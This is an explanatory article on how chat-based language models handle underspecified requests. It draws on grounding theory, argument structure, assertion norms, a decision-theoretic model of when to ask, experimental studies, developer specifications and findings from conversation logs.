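# Whether Chat-Based Language Models Justify Their Claims and Ask Clarifying Questions

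## What it means to justify a claim or ask for clarification

Chat-based language models are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person writes or says. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People consult them about health, law, money and homework, as they might consult a well-read friend. A friend who doesn't understand a question will usually ask what it means, and a friend who makes a surprising claim can usually explain the basis for it. Researchers can partly measure whether chat models do the same, but the measurements depend on distinctions that linguists and philosophers drew for human speakers, mostly long before chatbots were common.

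### How developers build a chat model

Developers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, they run the network over a vast store of text, which can reach several petabytes (Almotahari 2025, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*), and adjust the numbers so that the real continuation becomes more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions, so developers fine-tune it on example dialogues in which an assistant gives useful replies. In preference training, people or automated raters then judge the model's replies, and developers use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. Some models go through further reinforcement learning that teaches them to write out extended working, called a reasoning trace,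 before they answer. Developers can turn the amount of this working up or down (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues 2025, *Toward Reasonable Parrots*), and the user may or may not see it. None of these stages requires a model to check what a user meant or to have evidence for what it writes. A model learns to do these things only to the extent that the examples contain them and the scoring rewards them.

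### Common ground and the "O.K." test

When people talk, they rely on shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call this common ground, and they call adding to it grounding. A speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Before answering "no", Barbara checks by saying "have a car?", and Alan replies "yeah". Alan has not succeeded in asking his question until that check is resolved. The two need only believe that Barbara has understood well enough for their current purposes, so a call to directory assistance requires more checking than gossip does.

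Nods, murmurs and relevant replies all count as evidence of understanding. A chatbot that answers immediately therefore signals that it understood, even if it didn't. Clark and Brennan illustrate the risk with a film joke in which a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is very ticklish. His reply is so far off that she notices the mistake and rephrases, but a reader may not notice when a chatbot fluently answers the wrong question.

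Listeners ask clarifying questions to find out what a message meant or to get a detail they need in order to act on it. When they ask a follow-up question, they accept what the speaker said and want to know more. *Clarification in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Gabsdil, 2003) proposes telling the two apart by putting an acknowledgement such as "O.K." before the question. If the result sounds unnatural, the question is a clarifying one. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) applies this test to several examples. A listener who is told that a class has only two people in it may naturally ask "Two people?" but would hardly say "O.K. Two people?", because saying "O.K." would accept what the listener doubts. A lieutenant who hears of an accident can naturally say "O.K. Who is hurt?", so that question is a follow-up.

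The test misses some clarifying questions. A man following directions across a map says, "O.K. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" The sentence sounds fine, yet he is plainly checking what he heard. Benotti and Blackburn attribute this to the word "O.K.", which can mean that the listener has noticed being spoken to, has caught the words, has understood what they refer to, or has done what they asked. These meanings match four levels of action that Clark described, in which success at a higher level is evidence of success at every level below. Benotti and Blackburn therefore put evidence from the top level before the question. "O.K., I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" no longer works as a check on the instruction, so the man's original question was a clarifying one.

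The revised test suits chatbots well because their purpose is to carry out requests. It would be absurd for a chatbot to write a cover letter and then ask which job it is for, so that is a clarifying question. Asking whether to shorten the finished letter would be normal, so that is a follow-up. Many chatbot replies end with a similar offer. When Musi and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in the words of a child, how to persuade parents to buy a smartphone, it gave a strategy and then offered to help write the speech. Counting question marks would misclassify that offer as an attempt to clarify. It would also miss requests for clarification phrased as statements, which is how people most often phrase them, according to corpus studies that Benotti and Blackburn cite.

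Even researchers working from definitions find it hard to label clarification consistently. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) had three members of their team label a sample of dialogues, and much of the early disagreement was over clarification and follow-up. After discussion and a second round, they reached an average kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their clarification label is also broader than the one used here, because it includes remarks that clear up a misunderstanding without asking anything.

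### Five replies to an underspecified request

A request is underspecified when it leaves out a detail that the right answer depends on. For example, "How long is a football game?" is underspecified if the model does not know which country the user is in. The answer is 90 minutes in most of the world, but in the United States it is 60 minutes on the game clock and about three hours on television. An ambiguous word does not by itself make a request underspecified. If the user asked how many players each team has on the field, the model could answer eleven, which is correct for both sports.

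| Reply | What it might look like | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "Ninety minutes, in two halves of 45." | Noticing, unprompted, that the answer may concern another sport |
| Answer with a stated assumption | "Assuming you mean soccer, 90 minutes." | Correcting the assumption if it is wrong |
| Answer covering every reading | "Soccer: 90 minutes. American football: 60 minutes of play." | Picking out the relevant part |
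| Clarifying question | "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | Answering, then waiting for the reply |
| Abstention | "I can't say without knowing the sport." | Deciding whether to try again |

The best choice depends on the request. Covering every reading works for the football question because it has two main readings and each takes only a few words to answer. For an essay, or a word with nine senses, the same approach produces what Shaikh and colleagues call an overresponse, a reply that contains more than the user reasonably asked for. They class overresponses as an attempt to prevent misunderstanding, though a wasteful one. Stating an assumption gives the user an answer at once and shows where it might be wrong, but a test that looked only for questions would score it no better than the bare "ninety minutes". An abstention and a clarifying question may use nearly the same words,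 but only the question invites the user to supply the missing detail. Asking also has drawbacks, including an extra turn for the user.

### The parts of a justification

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into more parts than the usual premises and conclusion. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software built on his scheme so that people and language models could edit the same argument. For example, a chatbot might give this argument to someone with a troublesome phone: "The battery is probably worn out. The phone is four years old and switches off at 30 per cent."

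The claim is that the battery has worn out. The grounds are the facts offered for it, which are the phone's age and the early shutdowns. "Probably" is the qualifier, which limits the strength of the claim. The warrant is the rule that makes those facts relevant. In this case, the rule is that old batteries are worse at holding their voltage under load, so a phone can shut down while its meter still shows charge. The reply leaves this rule unstated, as arguments often do. Toulmin's scheme also allows for backing, which is support for the warrant, such as laboratory tests of ageing batteries. It also allows for a rebuttal, which is a condition under which the claim may be false, such as the phone having been left overnight in a freezing car.

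Separating the parts of an argument helps a reader see which one to dispute. The owner knows the age of the phone and has watched it switch off, so the grounds are not in doubt. But the owner would have to take the warrant on trust, because the reply gives no support for it. The parts also emerge in a natural order when someone questions a claim. In Toulmin's example, which *Toulmin’s Warrants* (2002) retells, a speaker says that Harry is a British subject. Asked why, the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked why that matters, the speaker gives the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects.

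### What an assertion commits a speaker to

Many philosophers hold that asserting a claim brings a duty to answer such challenges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes several versions of this view. For Charles Hamblin, speakers may not blatantly contradict what they have asserted. Robert Brandom adds that the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and in return the hearer may repeat it and build on it. John MacFarlane also lets the speaker withdraw the claim or pass responsibility to someone whose word the speaker relied on, as a citation does. The resulting norm is that whoever asserts something should be ready to defend it, explain it or take it back. Hedges such as "I think" and "probably" reduce the commitment, and "surely" increases it.

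Proposed standards for when a speaker may assert something include knowledge, belief and justification. Early experiments by John Turri suggested that ordinary people expect knowledge, or at least truth. Later experiments, by Markus Kneer and by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel, found that people consider a false statement acceptable if the speaker had good reason for it. Kneer's participants also rejected hunches as a sufficient basis, whether or not the hunch was true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest evidence favours justification. On some accounts, the justification required rises with the stakes. A cook who half remembers making a curry for a vegan dinner may tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but should not say so to a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose.

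Language models can recognise breaches of such norms, though perhaps not by considering the speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of the form "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Like people, the models mostly ranked these sentences between sensible ones and outright contradictions. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, and so was not committed to it, the models' acceptance of these sentences rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

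The researchers then asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately what state a speaker must be in to say each thing. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, and reasoning made the inconsistencies more frequent. The traces suggested that the models were recalling a rule about the paradox. The models also allowed the imaginary speaker to assert what she believed against her own evidence, which is a laxer standard than requiring justification. These results concern judgements about someone else's speech, and a model's own claims could be better or worse supported than the standard it applies to others.

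### Whether chatbots assert anything

The norm applies to speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots are speakers. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give reasons to take the idea seriously: chatbots have the function of informing people, they seem to shift between stating, asking and pretending, and they defend, explain and retract what they have said to an impressive degree. The case against rests on doubts about whether chatbots understand their sentences, hold beliefs and intentions, track what a listener thinks, or fall under the norms of assertion at all.

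Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the last of these doubts in *AI assertion*, arguing that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world and must be open to sanction by those it talks to. Some fine-tuned models may meet the first condition, but in their view no current chatbot meets the second, because losing credibility is not bad for it. They compare a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say it had been punished. Almotahari also concludes that chatbots do not assert, but bases the argument on respect. On this account, assertion at its best is cooperative, and a cooperative speaker respects listeners by caring about getting things right for them. Anyone who shows that respect in a joint venture deserves it in return. People owe chatbots no such respect, so chatbots cannot be showing it. The argument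 depends on its claim about reciprocity, and Almotahari concedes that the strict use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terms. In a keynote, Schlangen (2025) argued more briefly that assertion requires personhood and that chatbots, not being persons, produce only "loose talk".

Others look for a middle position. One proposal treats the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for someone else, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. Williams and Bayne object that usually no person chose or endorsed the particular sentence a general-purpose chatbot produces. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, agrees that proxies cannot account for who is responsible, and is left with a choice between denying that chatbots really speak and stretching the notion of responsibility to include them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, regards the exchange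 as make-believe in which the outputs are literally meaningless. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues instead that the sentences have their ordinary meaning by public convention, even if the chatbot does not mean anything by them. Williams and Bayne themselves propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as a toddler does when she answers a question about her day with "zoo!" The toddler has some of the abilities needed for assertion in partial form, and they think chatbots have a different mix of them.

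Whichever of these theories is right, a user can observe whether a reply comes with grounds and whether the model withdraws it when shown to be wrong. If anything, the sceptical theories make the grounds more important. A hearer who trusts a human witness relies partly on the fact that the witness will have to answer for the statement. If nobody answers for a chatbot's statement, the hearer has only the chatbot's track record and whatever evidence it supplies. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, concludes that a flat yes or no to a high-stakes question, such as whether a cabinet secretary is corrupt, needs a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest.

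*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames preference training for assertions that lack justification, and gives the example of a model that says a meeting is at 3 PM without access to a calendar. The example is fair, but the claim that such models assert things without access to justification is too broad, because a model that has just read the calendar has the same grounds as a secretary who has read it.

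Musi and colleagues propose building the norm into chatbots. Their "reasonable parrots" follow three principles: arguments should be relevant to the context, the chatbot should take responsibility for supplying evidence, and the conversation should be free to continue rather than end with a verdict. The name responds to the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat likely words without understanding them. In a demonstration, a single prompt sets up four characters. A Socratic parrot questions starting points, a Cynical one rebuts, an Eclectic one offers alternatives and an Aristotelian one points out fallacies. The parrots now ask the child who wants a smartphone "what makes your current phone insufficient?" and, after the child mentions that all their friends have new ones, warn about appeals to popularity.

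ChatGPT and Claude played all four parts when given that prompt, while Meta's Llama used only the Socratic and Cynical parrots. The demonstration did not measure whether anyone reasoned better afterwards. It also makes the user do much of the justifying. The question about the old phone could help the model tailor its advice, but in most of their other questions the parrots ask the child to defend the request. A person who only wanted to know how long a football game lasts might find replies from four parrots excessive.

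### Four questions about a justification

The phrase "the model justified its answer" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The battery reply shows the differences.

The model gave reasons for its advice when it mentioned the phone's age and the shutdowns instead of just saying "replace the battery."

The owner can check the facts about the phone but not the rule about old batteries, and adding "studies show" would not make the rule checkable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users scrutinise chatbot replies, distinguishes such attribution language from inspectable evidence, meaning a link or preserved source material that a reader could open. A link lets the reader check the claim, but the linked page may not support it.

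Researchers call an explanation faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. A model asked about a faulty phone might say "battery" because most complaints about that phone in its training text end with a new battery, and then compose an explanation based on other reasons. Each step of the explanation could be sound, but it could still mislead anyone who used it to predict what the model would say about the next phone.

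A model's confidence is warranted, or calibrated, if its answers are correct about as often as its wording suggests. For example, "probably" is fair if answers given with that word turn out right about as often as the word implies. Readers can't judge calibration from a single reply, however good the reasons look, because it takes a large number of answers and a record of which were correct.

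## When asking is worth its cost, and what developers tell their models to do

A clarifying question can prevent a wrong answer, but the user has to read it, reply and wait again. A standard way to weigh these effects in decision theory is to compare the expected value of each option. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The best option is the one with the highest expected value. The example below uses invented numbers to show which facts make a question worth asking.

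### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how long a football game is, and there is a 70 per cent chance they mean soccer and a 30 per cent chance they mean American football. A right answer is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −1. If the model answers for soccer, the expected value is (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1), or 0.4. If the model asks, the user names the sport and gets the right answer, so asking is worth 1 minus the inconvenience of the question. Asking is therefore better whenever that inconvenience is less than 0.6.

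More generally, if the more likely reading has probability *p*, asking is worthwhile when its cost is below 2(1 − *p*). When *p* is 50 per cent, the limit is 1, the full value of a right answer. At 95 per cent it falls to 0.1, so there is much less reason to ask when the context already shows that the user lives in Ohio.

This calculation assumes that a wrong answer stays wrong. In a chat, the user can often just say "I meant American football." If that correction costs 0.2, a wrong guess is worth 0.8 instead of −1, and answering at once has an expected value of (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.94. Asking is then better only if it costs less than 0.06, which is 30 per cent of the cost of a correction. The threshold is this low because every user has to answer a clarifying question, but only the 30 per cent whom the model misunderstood have to correct a wrong guess. Since both take a few words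 of typing, a question usually costs more than that.

Users can only correct mistakes they notice. If they notice half of the wrong guesses, answering is worth 0.67, and asking is better only if the burden of the question is below 0.33. Stating the assumption makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose reading the words "assuming you mean soccer" subtracts 0.01 from the answer's value, and nine in ten misunderstood users then spot the problem. The answer is worth about 0.88, and asking is better only if its burden is below 0.12. The model could also cover both sports, which is worth 1 minus the effort of reading the extra words. This is better than asking whenever a reader would rather skim one more sentence than answer a question.

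The result changes when the model can act as well as talk. Suppose a user with two friends called Alex tells an assistant to send Alex the rent, and the assistant is 95 per cent sure which Alex the user means. A correct payment is worth 1, but a payment to the wrong person is worth −20, because the user may never get the money back. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking is better than either unless the question is as much trouble as a correct payment is worth. Stating an assumption helps here only if the assistant does so before paying and waits for approval, which amounts to asking a question.

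| Situation | Expected value of acting on the likelier reading | Asking pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong guess stands | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The user notices half of wrong guesses | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The model states its assumption, and the user notices nine in ten | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| The user notices and corrects every wrong guess | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Irreversible payment, 95 per cent sure | −0.05 | 1.00 |

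The example assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that the user's reply settles which reading is right. An overconfident model will ask too rarely. If it gives its reading a 90 per cent chance of being right when the true figure is 60, and a wrong guess would go uncorrected, it will not ask questions costing more than 0.2, although questions costing up to 0.8 would be worthwhile.

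### How people decide whether to ask

People also weigh uncertainty and cost, though less exactly. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on when people ask for clarification. In the first, 125 English speakers read short scenarios. In one, a customer asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only the soft drinks, list only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether the menu had four drinks or eight, and whether the bartender could guess the customer's taste.

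When the menu was long, not knowing the customer's taste made the odds of asking almost five times as high as when participants were nearly certain of it, with a plausible range of about two to twelve times. When the menu was short, uncertainty had no clear effect on asking. Unsure participants tended instead to take the safe option of listing all the drinks, which was less laborious than with a long menu.

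In the second experiment, which concerned actions, another 120 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The researchers excluded two of them for failing attention checks. Going from one cabinet to two raised the average rating for asking by 20 points on a 100-point scale. A third cabinet hardly raised it further, even though it makes a random guess more likely to fail. Ratings for acting directly fell by 26 points with the second cabinet and by another 8 with the third. Some of that decline may come from the format, because someone willing to open any of the cabinets would naturally rate opening each one as less likely when there are three than when there are two.

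The stakes mattered less than the worked example would suggest. A mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points and lowered the rating for acting by 6.6. People were rating imagined situations, and they might be more careful in real ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the first experiment with a quantity called expected regret. It is the average amount by which the best available action falls short of what one would have done with full information. In the football example, the model falls short by 2 in 30 per cent of cases, so its expected regret is 0.6, the same as the limit on the cost of asking. In their model of the bartender, a short answer is worth 1 if it suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving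 it. The bartender finds the best of these answers, works out its expected regret *R*, and asks with probability

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(R − c)))

where *c* is the regret at which asking becomes as likely as not, and τ sets how sharply the probability rises around that point. A bartender who doesn't ask then chooses among the direct answers, favouring the more valuable ones.

The researchers estimated these quantities from the participants' choices. On average, the penalty for listing the whole menu was 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, *c* was 0.18 and τ was 3.6. The chance that the customer wanted the less likely kind of drink was 0.49 when the bartender had no clue and 0.17 when the taste was fairly clear. With these averages, the formula predicts that a bartender with a long menu and no clue asks about 62 per cent of the time, because the best answer is the full list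 and its regret is 0.32. If the menu is long but the taste is fairly clear, a short answer is best, regret falls to 0.17 and the asking rate falls to 49 per cent. With a short menu, the full list is best whether or not the taste is clear, so the rate is 44 per cent in both cases.

The model predicted how often participants asked, and it fitted the data significantly better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or effort. It predicted which short answer they gave less well, partly because they favoured whichever kind of drink the scenario mentioned last. The researchers fitted the model only to the bar experiment, and neither experiment varied the cost of asking. *c* can be read as that cost, but nobody has yet checked whether it rises when, say, the customer is in a hurry.

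A chatbot can print a list of eight drinks almost instantly, while a bartender has to recite them aloud. The effort then falls on the reader, but eight lines are easy to skim, so the chatbot has less reason to ask a clarifying question than the bartender did. It would have more reason to ask if the alternative were writing eight versions of a cover letter, which would take the reader much longer to get through.

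### Which answers the model can give

A language model that asks which reading the user meant may be unable to answer the one they choose. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers that a question allows, and model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model can reliably give. For example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can reliably give only the 2016 answer has no choice to offer the user, even though the question has two correct answers.

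They use "clarification" to mean a rewritten question that specifies one reading, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?", not a question to the user. A valid rewrite must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. Rewrites that lead to the same answer count as the same clarification. So if every correct answer has at least one rewrite, each answer corresponds to one group of rewrites, and counting answers is the same as counting the readings that matter. That is why the earlier question about the number of players on a football team needs no clarifying.

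Their method, CircleClar, uses this link to find out which answers a model has available. It works from the model's replies alone, without access to its internal numbers:

1. The model lists all the plausible answers to the original question, six times over, and the program merges answers that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer on the merged list, the model writes a question that should have only that answer.
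3. The model answers each new question ten times.
4. The program keeps an answer if it comes back in at least six of the ten attempts and more often than any other.

If no answer survives, the model should abstain. If one answer survives, the model should give it, and if two or more survive, it should ask the user which reading they meant. Invented answers tend not to survive, because the model can't arrive at them again.

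Tang and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA collection and on 100 they had checked by hand. The checking mattered because some of the original questions were not really ambiguous. For example, "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" had counted as ambiguous because annotators had given different answers for 2014, 2016 and 2017. The researchers also used 96 ambiguous database requests from another collection, AMBROSIA.

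They compared CircleClar with three other ways of finding a model's answers. One sampled 50 replies to the original question, and another had the model list the plausible answers once. The third adapted an earlier method, ICE, which generates several rewrites, answers each and pools the results. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a method includes answers it shouldn't or misses ones it should include.

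| Method | GPT-5.4-mini, checked ambiguous questions | GPT-5.5, checked ambiguous questions | Qwen3-4B, questions with one answer | GPT-5.5, questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 samples | 55.5 | 61.8 | 54.2 | 88.7 |
| One list | 59.4 | 68.5 | 48.7 | 87.7 |
| ICE | 63.9 | 77.9 | 43.9 | 88.5 |
| CircleClar | 74.1 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 87.2 |

CircleClar had the best score in seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set that contained ambiguous questions. It helped weaker models most, mainly by removing wrong answers. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, it did barely better than asking for a single list and worse than ICE, although the researchers had tuned ICE's cut-off separately for each model and question set. On the database requests, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 with a single list and 48.6 with CircleClar. The comparison may also favour CircleClar somewhat,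 because the researchers used a stricter version of CircleClar's own test to decide which answers a model really had available. They counted an answer as available if the model returned it in at least nine of ten attempts at the dataset's own rewrite.

CircleClar was also the best method overall at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Telling a model the rule and letting it decide gave little consistent improvement over a generic instruction to ask when a question was ambiguous. However, a method could rightly choose to ask even when both answers it had found were wrong. CircleClar is also slow. With two candidate answers, the model must produce 28 outputs before it replies, not counting the calls that judge whether answers match.

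The rule itself can favour answering when asking would be better. Suppose a model recognises that the snake question could concern either film but can name the actor only for the likelier one. With the probabilities and values from the football example, answering at once yields 0.4. If the model asks, it can answer 70 per cent of users and tell the rest that it doesn't know, which is worth 0. Asking therefore yields 0.7 minus its cost, which is better than answering at once if the cost is below 0.3, but the rule still has the model answer. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A model that has no information about the 1967 film can't ask about it, but it can include "in the 2016 film" in its answer, and a user who meant the 1967 cartoon will see the mistake.

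### What a question costs a chatbot user

The bartender in the experiments has a customer standing at the bar who can reply in a second, whereas a chatbot's user may have switched to another task while the model was working. Tsvilodub and colleagues list the drawbacks of asking as time, effort, delay and sometimes embarrassment, such as looking incompetent to a superior. Embarrassment doesn't apply to a chatbot, but its questions still take users' time and effort and cause delay.

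OpenAI's product decisions offer some indirect evidence about what users will tolerate. In January 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened one model's thinking time after observing that "users prefer faster responses". In March it advertised GPT-5.4 as delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth". That model could show a plan at the start of its reply, so users could redirect it while it was still working. The plan serves as a stated assumption for a long task, and users who are happy with it don't have to do anything.

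This evidence is limited because waiting for a model to think is different from answering its question, and the notes give no figures for either. A preference for speed is also weak evidence about users who got a fast reply and didn't notice that the model had misunderstood them, since they would have had no reason to complain.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

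For ordinary requests, the same version instructs the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to make an attempt. If someone wants a list of notable alumni of "U of R" and the context gives no further hints, the model might say that it is assuming the University of Rochester and not the University of Richmond, and then go ahead. Stating the assumption, as in the worked example, works well here because a Richmond graduate would notice the mistake at once and could correct it in one word.

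In September 2025, OpenAI added more specific rules for assistants that act on a user's behalf. Such an assistant should stay within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, as a consultant would. It should also prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose any irreversible actions. Like asking in the payment example, a reversible approach limits the harm from a mistake. An assistant that moves the desktop files into a folder can guess instead of asking, since the user can move them back.

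OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part called "consider context carefully" covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence of what a user wants. In the football example, such evidence makes one reading more likely, which reduces the need to ask. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). By his account of the new text, a model facing an ambiguous question should cover the possible readings if it can, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check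 with users when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

The new version also warns against guessing too freely. It criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's own. The worked example doesn't include this reason to ask. If someone tells an assistant to send an angry email, the assistant may predict quite accurately that they will regret it, but OpenAI wants it to raise the point and let the user decide.

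The rule about controlling side effects used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override, but it is now a user-level rule, which users can explicitly waive. Mowshowitz regrets the change. It lets people decide for themselves when confirmations are useful, and someone who sends forty small payments a day might reasonably want fewer confirmations. But a user who waives confirmation with small payments in mind may later ask for a large one, which the model could then send without checking.

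These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, the company said its released models did not yet fully follow it. In March 2026 it published a set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how closely models follow the Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's counterpart, which it calls a constitution, describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The two companies take similar positions on clarification, though. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It notes that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude carries out alone. Claude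 should look for ways to avoid this, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or making its choices clear and easy to undo. However, Anthropic considers a pause for confirmation most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

A model can also ask the user a question and keep working while it waits, an option the worked example didn't include. This removes most of the delay, and if the reply shows that the model guessed wrong, only the work done in the meantime is wasted. It suits long tasks better than quick answers, which are finished before anyone could reply.

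The constitution also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Claude may explore ideas freely in the working it writes before an answer, but that working should lead into the answer and reflect the real reasons for it, which is faithfulness in the sense introduced earlier. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI likewise wants its models to be truthful about what they know and where they are uncertain. The 2025 Model Spec, however, states that some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden text that users see at most in summary, because the text may contain content that breaks OpenAI's rules and because competitors could benefit from it. Users of those models have to judge an answer by the justification in the reply. Asking for faithful reasoning does not guarantee it, and later sections cover tests of both stated reasons and stated confidence.

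### Answering first or asking first

The argument for answering first is that a chatbot can produce an attempt quickly. A human assistant who misunderstands a request may waste an afternoon on the wrong report, so it makes sense to ask beforehand, whereas a chatbot may waste only half a minute. Its attempt can also help clarify the request, since people often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. Someone who asks for a wedding speech may not be able to say what tone they'd like until they've read two paragraphs of a draft and found it too solemn. Questions also delay everyone, including the majority whom the model had understood correctly. A model trained to ask more may start asking about things that don't matter, a problem that training experiments have had to address.

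Those who favour asking first can accept all of this and still object that it depends on users noticing mistakes. A bad wedding speech is easy to recognise, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and then they may not know that it depends on something they left out. Someone who asks for the usual dose of a medicine, without mentioning that it is for a child, may receive a correct adult dose and have no reason to doubt it. In the terms of the worked example, the chance of correction would be close to zero and the loss far greater than 1, so even a tiresome question would be worth asking. Stating an assumption helps here only if the user sees why it matters, and the words "for an adult" are easy to skip. The user would find it hard to answer "Who is it for?" without mentioning the child.

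Both arguments are sound for the cases they describe. For most everyday requests, it is better to answer and state any assumption that could change the answer. Asking first is better when the action is hard to undo, when a mistake would be both serious and hard for the user to spot, or when a wrong attempt would waste significant time. A model needs to tell these situations apart, because always answering or always asking will serve some users badly.

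## What records of real conversations show

Researchers use logs, the stored records of conversations with real users, to study how often chatbots ask questions in practice. One of the largest public collections is WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. Logs contain people's actual requests, including gaps and typing errors. They don't record what the user had in mind, so researchers often have to infer from the next message whether the reply was what the user wanted.

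### How often chat models ask

Shaikh and colleagues compared three sets of English dialogues. They took 55,344 conversations from WildChat, one per user, and 13,100 from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that ran on OpenAI's models. The third set was 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person wants something such as a hotel room or a restaurant table and another person plays a computer assistant.

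The researchers sorted each side's acts into three groups. Advancing acts, such as acknowledgements and follow-up questions, show that the conversation is going well. Disambiguating acts are attempts to prevent a misunderstanding by clarifying or overresponding. Addressing acts deal with a misunderstanding that has already happened. The user may correct it directly (a repair), as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", put the same request in other words (a reformulation), or give up and bring the request to a new session within 30 minutes (a restart).

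GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, labelled the messages. The researchers tested it on 108 messages that three of them had labelled by hand. Its average F1 score was 0.75 out of 1, but its score for clarification was 0.67, based on seven examples. Because clarifications are so rare, small errors can distort the measured rate. If the model wrongly marks one message in a hundred as a clarification, those errors make up half of a 2 per cent rate.

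The table gives the share of each side's messages that received each label.

| Act | Chat models | Users of chat models | People playing the assistant | Users talking to those people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 2% | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Overresponse | 45% | 0% | 5% | not given |
| Reformulation | not given | 5% | not given | 4% |
| Repair | not given | 18% | not given | 3% |

The figures for repair and reformulation by users of chat models may be swapped. Shaikh and colleagues also found that, among WildChat users with more than one session, 10.7 per cent of sessions were restarts, which they describe as higher than the rate of repair. Even if the figures are swapped, people corrected or reworded their requests much more often with a chatbot than with a human assistant.

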